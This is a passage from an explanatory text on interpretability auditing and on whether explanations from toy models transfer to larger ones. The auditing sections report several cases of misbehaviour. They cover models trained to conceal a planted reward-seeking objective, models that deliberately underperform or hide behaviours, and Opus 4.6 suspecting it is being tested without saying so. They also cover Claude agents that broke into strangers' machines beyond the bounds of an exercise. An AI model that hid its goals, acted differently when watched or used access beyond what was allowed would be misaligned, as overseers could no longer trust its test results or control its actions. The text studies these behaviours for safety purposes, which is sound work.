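To test whether the feature helps to cause the model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes, the auditors weaken it and count how many recipes still contain chocolate. For comparison, they weaken a randomly chosen feature by the same amount. If chocolate falls from 80% of recipes to 20% when they weaken the suspected feature, but stays near 80% when they weaken the random one, the suspected feature probably helps to cause the habit.

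Finally, the auditors report what they did not examine, because a verdict of "no problem found" is hard to interpret without this. If 300 randomly chosen conversations show no sign of some behaviour, the auditors can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of such conversations, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still misbehave in nearly 10,000 of them. The calculation applies only to conversations like those in the sample, so the report should list the languages, tools, conversation lengths and layers of the model that the auditors left out.

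### A blind test with a planted objective

The chocolate example comes from a 2025 exercise in which Samuel Marks and co-workers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams who did not know the objective to find it.

The objective concerned the reward model, a separate network that scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the objective was planted. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including one for chocolate in recipes and one against recommending doctors. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The habits therefore all came from a single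 aim, to do whatever the model believed would score well.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the teams had used interpretability tools productively.

It is harder to say how much those tools contributed. Trenton Bricken and co-workers later had AI agents audit the same model. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder was mainly a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents. They also say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to that data. Developers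 have that access when they audit their own models, but outside auditors may not.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits succeed, and nobody can repeat the auditing game after learning the answer.

### AuditBench

To get enough repetitions, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expect.

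The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. The weaker method showed the model replies that did not admit to it, and the stronger method also penalised replies that did.

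The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools and ended each by listing ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools were black-box ones, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the auditor removes the usual chat formatting and lets the model continue raw text. The agent rarely did this well unaided, and it never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When a second AI model wrote a varied set of openings and ran them all, the success rate rose to 58.0%. The same kind of help raised the success rate to 51.6% for prefilling and 53.2% for user sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its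 own.

The researchers also tried five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The tools' average effect depended heavily on how the target model had been trained.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with internal tools, compared with conversation alone |
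|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Weaker | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Within one percentage point |
| Invented documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

On the models in the last row, nine of the 12 added tools, including black-box ones, did worse than conversation alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best imitates future frontier models, so an auditor can't assume that the first row is the relevant one.

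Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Using conversation alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, but the best black-box tools still did slightly better, with 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent discover this, but user sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts because the model repeatedly generated users who said they worked there.

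The agent often had the right evidence but could not use it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced false confessions, which the agent followed up.

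Some of these failures are due to the agent, and a more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. Some problems in a model may also never show up in conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and co-workers, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Translating internal activity into English

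Much of the agent's difficulty was in turning a list of active features into a hypothesis. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to make this easier by describing the model's internal activity in ordinary sentences.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activity of a single layer at a single token, inserted into its prompt as if it were a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original activity. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as

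fraction explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activity) / (error from always guessing the average activity).

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction explained is 0.70. The evaluated NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first train both on summaries written by Claude, so that the verbaliser starts with readable English. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information it used was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

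The descriptions still contain many false claims. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, about 64% of claims about general themes were accurate, compared with 24% of claims about specific quotations or numbers. The researchers therefore pay more attention to themes than to details, and more attention to claims that recur over several tokens. The accuracy figures cover claims that anyone can check against the text the model was processing, but there is no such text for checking claims about what the model suspects or intends.

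To establish a cause, auditors need experiments, and the reconstructor makes one kind fairly easy. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then a user's request for an odd number. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and had the reconstructor convert both versions back into activity. Adding the difference to the model's own activity produced more odd numbers than adding a random direction did. This is good evidence that the description had identified something the model was using. But the set-up was artificial, small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the result did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

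Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model with the planted chocolate habit. According to The Decoder, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the root cause in 12% of runs, while agents limited to conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never did. The NLA's own training did not include the documents about the fictional study, so it was not simply repeating them from that training, although it had started as a copy of the planted model.

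However, the researchers knew where to look, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not. They read the layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual habits and did not mention reward models. Agents with training data had a similar difficulty. Those that could search only the early data typically looked up "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once, but those with all the data did worse because they searched mainly the later stages.

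### Suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not voice

Developers test a model to learn how it will behave in use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show, it gave no written sign of suspecting a test. But the NLA's description of the model's internal activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

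A response counted as test-aware if at least one of 50 tokens sampled from it at random had a description that referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of responses only on the blackmail test.

The 5% line matters because looking at 50 tokens gives 50 chances of a false alarm. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 4.9% of responses would count as aware by accident. In a check on 50 records of real coding work, the method flagged 2, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms therefore appear to be rare, although 50 records is a small sample.

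The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test it was below the rate of written suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. The researchers advise using it to compare one test with another, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

This limitation matters to anyone who wants to correct a test result, because the correction depends almost entirely on how often the model recognises the test, and NLAs cannot yet supply that number. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, and only when it does not recognise the test. If it recognises the test in 40% of runs, it misbehaves in 1 in 60 of the others, or 1.7%. If it recognises the test in 95% of runs, it misbehaves in 20% of the others.

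A more direct approach is to suppress the suspicion and see what the model does. In its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic calculated a direction from the difference between the model's activity on a prompt saying the model was being tested and its activity on a matched prompt. Anthropic then subtracted this direction, at increasing strengths, during nine alignment tests. In six of them, the model had shown almost no awareness of being tested to begin with. In the other three, both the NLA measure and the model's written suspicions fell steadily as the strength increased.

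Writing down fewer suspicions of being tested is a change in a model's behaviour, but safety depends on how often the model does something harmful. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured something closer to this in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder reports that the models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from their written reasoning, and less often when the researchers added them. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in Opus 4.6 and earlier models. A good result on a test that the model recognised is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

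### From odd behaviour to its cause

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. For years the team had mainly aimed to understand networks completely by taking them apart. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misbehaviour they do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led it to act.

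The NLA research includes two small investigations of this kind. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" was not the trigger. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions named the eventual language long before the model used it and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

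The model seemed to be guessing at the user's "real" first language from very weak clues. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English for training and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. They knew what to search for because of the internal evidence, which had also ruled out the obvious trigger. To learn how much of the language switching those examples caused, someone would have to retrain the model without them and measure how much switching remained.

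The other investigation began when automated tests showed Opus 4.6 ignoring the output of its tools. In one test, the researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. That might have been an attempt to deceive the user. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own figure.

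The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature contributed to an output. Features for an answer ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question, and they outweighed a feature for 92 from the calculator. This evidence largely settles where the 491 came from, but it does not explain why the model did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive, which is plausible but depends on how the descriptions are interpreted.

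Serious incidents are harder to investigate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes the case involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally broke its practice target and tried eight times to leave the exercise, without success. It then looked for another way to finish, found a stranger's machine, and used a password from a file to take control of it. The model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of the passages of its written reasoning.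 When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time.

These findings support the view that the model was mistaken about its target, and Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the other three. But the findings come from what the model wrote and how it answered questions later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the model may work out something new when asked, and that it may not answer honestly. Reading its internal activity at the moment it chose the machine could show whether it had a suspicion it didn't write down. Reading a whole incident this way is impractical, because the NLA writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, and the researchers put the limit at around 10,000 tokens of transcript. Investigators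 therefore have to choose which moments to read, and they may choose the wrong ones.

The search for incidents also shows why auditors should report what they left out. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting material for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. If nobody had noticed the gap, three incidents would have looked like the complete count. Anthropic then ran a simple scan over 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

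Even when the facts are clear, the cause an investigator names may be very general. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents known by then to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An engineer can see fairly clearly what to fix from the first cause, but the other two describe the behaviour without identifying what in training produced it.

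### Amodei's hope for a reliable check-up

In April 2025, Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years.

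The results so far do not suggest that any tool is about to meet the 2027 goal. On the one planted model where researchers tested both, NLAs did better than sparse autoencoders but still found the cause in only about one run in eight without access to the training data. On AuditBench, internal tools helped mainly with the easiest models, although an agent based on a newer and larger model than Haiku 4.5 might have benefited more from them. Both large interpretability teams have also stopped aiming for the complete understanding that such a scan might seem to require. Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a year before Anthropic's team did. Amodei's longer deadline has not yet passed, and NLAs, which Anthropic published 13 months after his essay, have already helped researchers find faulty training data that nobody had known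 to look for.

A check-up also needs a known rate of missed problems. Doctors can learn how often scans miss tumours from patients' later histories, but nobody has a full list of a production model's flaws to compare with the auditors' findings. Planted flaws supply such a list, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. Julian Minder and co-workers, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that the kind of narrow training used to plant flaws changes a small part of the model's internal activity in ways that researchers can read easily. A flaw that developed over the whole of training might be more spread out. Planted flaws are also harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained the models to hide them, whereas nobody trained Opus 4.6 to hide its habit of answering in Russian. A success rate on planted flaws could therefore be too high or too low for natural ones, and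 anyone who cites it in a safety argument should say which natural flaws it is supposed to represent.

The cause of a problem in one model may also be absent from the next. According to SC Media, Anthropic said that many of the behaviours in the Opus 4.6 incident had changed considerably as its training developed over later generations of models. The explanation for the Russian answers is easier to reuse, because a developer can search the next training set for translated prompts with untranslated answers before training begins. If the next model still switches languages after that, there is another cause, and the auditors will have to start again from the model's behaviour.

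## Carrying a toy-model explanation to frontier-scale training

Researchers can take a toy model apart completely, but nobody deploys toy models. A safety argument that rests on one assumes that a finding from a network with a few hundred thousand weights also holds in a network with hundreds of billions. Four different things might carry over:

- **the algorithm**, meaning the steps by which the model gets from input to output;
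- **the components** that carry out those steps, such as particular attention heads;
- **the order** in which abilities form during training;
- **the timing**, meaning how many training steps or tokens each ability takes to form.

Any of these four can carry over without the others. A developer might be confident that its next model will copy repeated text by the usual two-head method without knowing which heads will do it or when in training they will form. So the claim that an explanation transfers to large models is too vague to check unless it specifies which of the four carries over.

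### How grokking experiments differ from pretraining

Language models acquire many of their abilities in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Pretraining differs from the grokking experiments in at least four ways.

- **The dataset is open.** The addition table that Nanda and colleagues used has exactly 12,769 entries, so they could test the network on the entries they had held back. Web text has no such boundary. It may contain a test question, a paraphrase of it, or a statement of the rule, which makes it hard to tell memorising from generalising.
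- **The model sees most text about once.** By the time it had finished grokking, the addition network had seen each of its roughly 3,800 training sums about 14,000 times. A language model has much less chance to memorise its whole dataset first, so the long delay that defines grokking may never arise.
- **Weight decay is weaker.** In the addition network, each step shrank every weight by 0.1%, so a weight that nothing else supported would halve in about 700 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are common values for language models, it would take about 23,000 steps. The pressure that cleared away the memorised answers is therefore much lower.
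- **There are thousands of tasks.** The addition network had nothing else to learn, so its test loss showed when it learned to add. A language model learns many abilities at once, in shared components, and its overall loss can hide a change in any one of them.

Barez and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 survey that current studies have not shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over directly to large-scale pretraining. This rules out applying numbers from those results, such as the length of the delay or the critical dataset size, to pretraining at that scale. However, the researchers accept that general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour.

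Similar behaviour can have different causes, though. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that saw their data only once and still improved suddenly. They did badly on training and test examples alike until the jump, so they had no memorised solution to clear away. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically, which can grok without weight decay. In that model, the network can have almost learned the right pattern and still score badly because it has also fitted irrelevant details of the training data.

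### The same algorithm in different heads

The most direct evidence on whether a circuit persists through longer training and at larger scale comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They also tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, but only for behaviour.

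They chose four tasks that even small models can do. In the best-understood task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". At each checkpoint, they searched automatically for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. A second group passes this on, which steers later heads away from "John". A final group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the score of the repeated name. To find out how much the model relied on each step, Tigges and colleagues compared two kinds of damage:

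importance = (effect of disrupting the heads in the account) / (effect of disrupting every head that could do that job).

The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed fairly stable across checkpoints and were also high in the larger models.

The heads themselves changed during training. One head in the fifth layer began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model's performance held up. A safety argument that described the three steps would still have been right after this change, but one that named the head would not.

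These results cover simple tasks and a single family of models, all trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach an answer, would show different trends. Even on the name task, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used. The heads that lower the score of repeated names improved performance in Pythia but harmed it in the model where other researchers first described the circuit.

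Changing the architecture or the training method can alter the components much more. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in part for copying from the context. They formed only four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but copied random sequences better. Ranking the models' copying ability by their number of induction heads would therefore have given the wrong order. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that gain layers during training, four at a time in the main example. Strong induction heads reappeared at the same position in layers separated by multiples of four, so the growth method partly determined where the heads formed.

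Researchers have found induction heads in models of every size they have screened, up to 66 billion parameters. But Olsson and colleagues found the weights of large models much harder to analyse, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences. A head that passes this test in a large model does the same job as one in a two-layer model, but the test doesn't show whether it does so in the same way.

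### How language models add

Language models can also add, so they can be compared with the network that adds by rotation. The tasks differ because ordinary sums don't wrap round at 113.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the period-10 circle, for example, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, the angles of 36 and 59 add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6° apart, so it is better for estimating the size of the answer than for finding its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add by combining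 such rotations, much as the toy network does.

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and co-workers had instead traced arithmetic in several language models to a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each apply a narrow rule, such as raising the scores of all answers within a certain range or with a certain remainder. No single rule determines the answer, but together they usually do.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, also from 2025, found something in between when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

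The three accounts conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows a pattern with period 10, so a rule about last digits and a wave may describe the same activity. The remaining disagreement is over whether one algorithm organises the whole calculation. The use of repeating patterns seems to carry over from the toy model. However, the toy network's frequencies depended on its random starting weights, whereas the periods in language models suit numbers written in base ten. The toy network also did not need a separate estimate of size.

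The toy model would have been a good guide to where to look in a language model, because the language model also contained waves. It would have given much weaker support to the claim that a language model adds correctly on every input, since a collection of narrow rules can fail on inputs that few of the rules cover.

### In-context learning that fades

A toy model can also raise a worry that may not apply to large models. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and others studied small transformers that learned to label images. The models first used the examples in the context, then gradually switched to answers stored in their weights, even as the training loss kept falling. Barez and colleagues add that regularisation, such as weight decay, affects how long the models keep using the context.

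In earlier work by Stephanie Chan and co-workers, models trained on the same task developed in-context learning only when items appeared in clusters and the data included many rare classes. When the researchers spread the same content evenly, the models memorised it.

In these experiments the model could eventually memorize the labels instead of reading them from the context. Much of what a language model reads, such as a new character's name, is not in its memory, so it has to use the context. This may be why Olsson and colleagues saw their in-context learning score stay level to the end of training. The toy result shows that a model can abandon a mechanism while its loss improves. This is a good reason to keep checking for the mechanism in a frontier model, although it does not show that the model will abandon it.

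### Many small jumps and a smooth curve

A language model's abilities might grow unevenly even though its loss usually falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains this possibility by suggesting that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used chunks first.

Suppose that the most useful quantum matters for some share of the text, the next for a quarter of that share, the third for a ninth, and the k-th for 1/k². Suppose also that learning a quantum removes all the avoidable error on its share. After n quanta, the avoidable error that remains is proportional to

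1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …, which is roughly 1/n.

After 10 quanta, 5.8% of the original error is left, and after 100, 0.6% is left. Learning the 101st removes 0.006% of the original error, too little to notice on a graph of the loss. But a test of that one skill would go from failure to success. With thousands of quanta learned at different times, the total loss looks smooth and follows a power law like the ones researchers observe.

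Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on toy datasets. They then automatically sorted a language model's behaviour into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the power law the theory requires. The theory does better on model size than on training time. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training, and proposes alternatives, including one in which a network begins learning one skill as it finishes another.

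Other work supports the idea that models learn common skills first. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the order in which language models learn words depends mainly on word frequency. Tigges and colleagues found that most Pythia models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and immediately afterwards learned to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Function-vector heads appeared after induction heads in Pythia, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports the same order in models that grew during training.

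The order in which models learn abilities is therefore one of the results more likely to carry over, at least between models that learn from similar data. It is less useful for anticipating dangerous abilities, because a developer would need to know how often the training data requires an ability that nobody has yet seen. Reinforcement learning can also later reward skills that were rare in the original text.

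### Reports of grokking in pretraining

Three studies report delayed generalisation in language models, and each needed a new substitute for the training and test sets of the original experiments.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. To test copying, they gave the model 50 random sequences, repeated the start of one, and checked whether the model continued it correctly. The training loss had settled by 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at about 15 billion. Dropout, which affects grokking in toy networks, made the jump happen earlier, at 10 billion.

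Training loss and copying accuracy measure different tasks, so the resemblance is only suggestive. The model may have needed longer to learn a hard kind of copying, without first memorising anything. Lv and colleagues also calculated the in-context learning score devised by Olsson and colleagues, which levelled off after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before the model could pass the copying test. Nominally the same ability can therefore appear at very different times depending on the test.

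*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They compared groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. The loss settled at different times for different groups, and accuracy on the related questions rose later, with longer delays for harder material. This differs from classic grokking, in which all the data share a single delay.

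They also looked for an internal sign of the change and found that similar texts increasingly took the same route through the experts as accuracy rose. The difference between routes had a correlation with benchmark accuracy of between −0.93 and −0.98, depending on the subject. But with at most ten checkpoints, almost any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly. The definition of memorised also uses the final loss, so nobody could have applied it during the run.

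In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise this study for having no validation set and for fine-tuning the checkpoints before testing them, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". They classed a pair as "seen" if its key phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", appeared word for word in the training text.

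The seen group reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before the unseen group on five grammatical patterns. The researchers started with 67 patterns, but most were too easy, too hard or unsuitable for the method. Six qualified, and they dropped one, which showed no delay, from the main analysis. Splitting the pairs at random did not produce similar delays, so the sizes of the groups do not explain the result. But phrases that occur in real text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier for a different reason. The model may also have been trained on thousands of other sentences that follow the grammatical rule.

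These studies give fair evidence that some abilities improve well after a related measure has levelled off. None of them found a memorised solution and a general one competing inside the model, which is what the toy explanation describes. A lag of a few hundred steps is also far shorter than the million-step run that made grokking famous.

### When induction heads will form

Timing seems the least likely of the four to carry over, because even identical toy networks grokked at different times. For induction heads, however, there is now a formula. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on the number of texts the model reads before each update (B) and the length of each text in tokens (C):

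tokens before induction heads emerge ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

The formula gives about 46 million tokens with 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, and about 407 million with 512 texts. This difference helps explain why earlier studies put the transition anywhere from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. Model size made no significant difference across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

Calculated and observed timing correlated at 0.986, but that still allows sizeable errors in a single case. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, while Yin and Steinhardt saw the heads form at about 2.1 billion. Part of the gap comes from how formation is defined, since Aoyama and colleagues mark the point where the heads' scores begin to rise. Pythia also has no checkpoints between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens.

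They fitted the formula to finished runs, so the correlation doesn't come from successful forecasts, though anyone could now use the formula to make one. They trained models only up to 350 million parameters and relied on Pythia's saved checkpoints for larger ones. They also found that beyond about 128 texts per update, increasing the batch size had less effect on the timing. Lv and colleagues, who used large batches, found that copying took about 38,000 updates whatever the batch size. Frontier developers also use large batches, so the formula may be least reliable for the models they would want to apply it to.

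The circuit explanation helped identify what else to vary, though it was not the source of the formula. Induction heads copy what followed a token the last time it appeared, so Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often tokens recurred and how often the same token followed them again. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred.

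An effect found in a toy task can even reverse in ordinary text. In ordinary text, induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer. Nicolas Zucchet and co-workers found the opposite in an artificial recall task, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that longer contexts slow their formation. Aoyama and colleagues think both results can be right. A longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from, but it also makes the right token harder to find. The artificial task isolates this difficulty, while in ordinary text the benefits seem to outweigh it.

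### The objection from complexity

Some critics think that trying to scale up such explanations is misguided. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

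Their argument about size is more specific. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones.

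An explanation can fail to carry over even within one model. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months identifying components that seemed responsible for a task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

One reply is that a safety argument seldom needs a description of the whole model. A short account of one mechanism can be accurate, and the three-step account of the name task stayed accurate for most of a long training run. This answers the argument about size, but only partly answers the one about rare cases. Tigges and colleagues accepted any circuit that reproduced 80% of the model's performance, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect trouble in the remaining 20%. Their objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that "the model never does this" than against the claim that "this is how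 the model usually does it".

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons. But careful circuit research can also arrive at the kind of higher-level description they want, as it did in Pythia, where the algorithm persisted while the individual heads involved changed. Findings from their method also have to be tested for transfer. Barez and colleagues note that the directions that represent concepts keep drifting after they form, and that a probe trained at one checkpoint performs worse at another.

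In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott also judged the practical returns from interpretability to be "roughly nonexistent". Later interpretability research on Claude Opus 4.6 led researchers to mistranslated training data. A few successes like this weaken the claim about returns, but they concern a finished model and do little to show that toy-model explanations scale.

### A checklist for a claimed transfer

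1. **State what transfers.** Write down whether the claim concerns the algorithm, the components, the order or the timing, and accept only evidence about that one.
2. **Describe both models.** Give their sizes, architectures, training data, batch sizes and stages of training. For each difference, say why it should not matter.
3. **Check the sizes in between.** A finding that holds at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters is a better bet at 100 billion than one that weakens along the way, as the role of induction heads in few-shot learning did.
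4. **Repeat the intervention at the largest size you can afford.** A similar learning curve or attention pattern is a reason to run the experiment, and cannot replace it.
5. **Use a second family of models.** Models that share data and design may agree for that reason alone.
6. **Change the task slightly.** Reword the prompts, lengthen the context and include rare inputs, then report how much of the behaviour the explanation still covers.
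7. **Put a number on timing before the run starts.** State the expected step or token count and the largest error the safety argument could tolerate. If being wrong by a factor of two would let a dangerous ability form between tests, test more often.
8. **Set a date for checking again.** Further training can replace the heads, and a new dataset or architecture can replace the algorithm.

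## Getting advance warning of a dangerous capability

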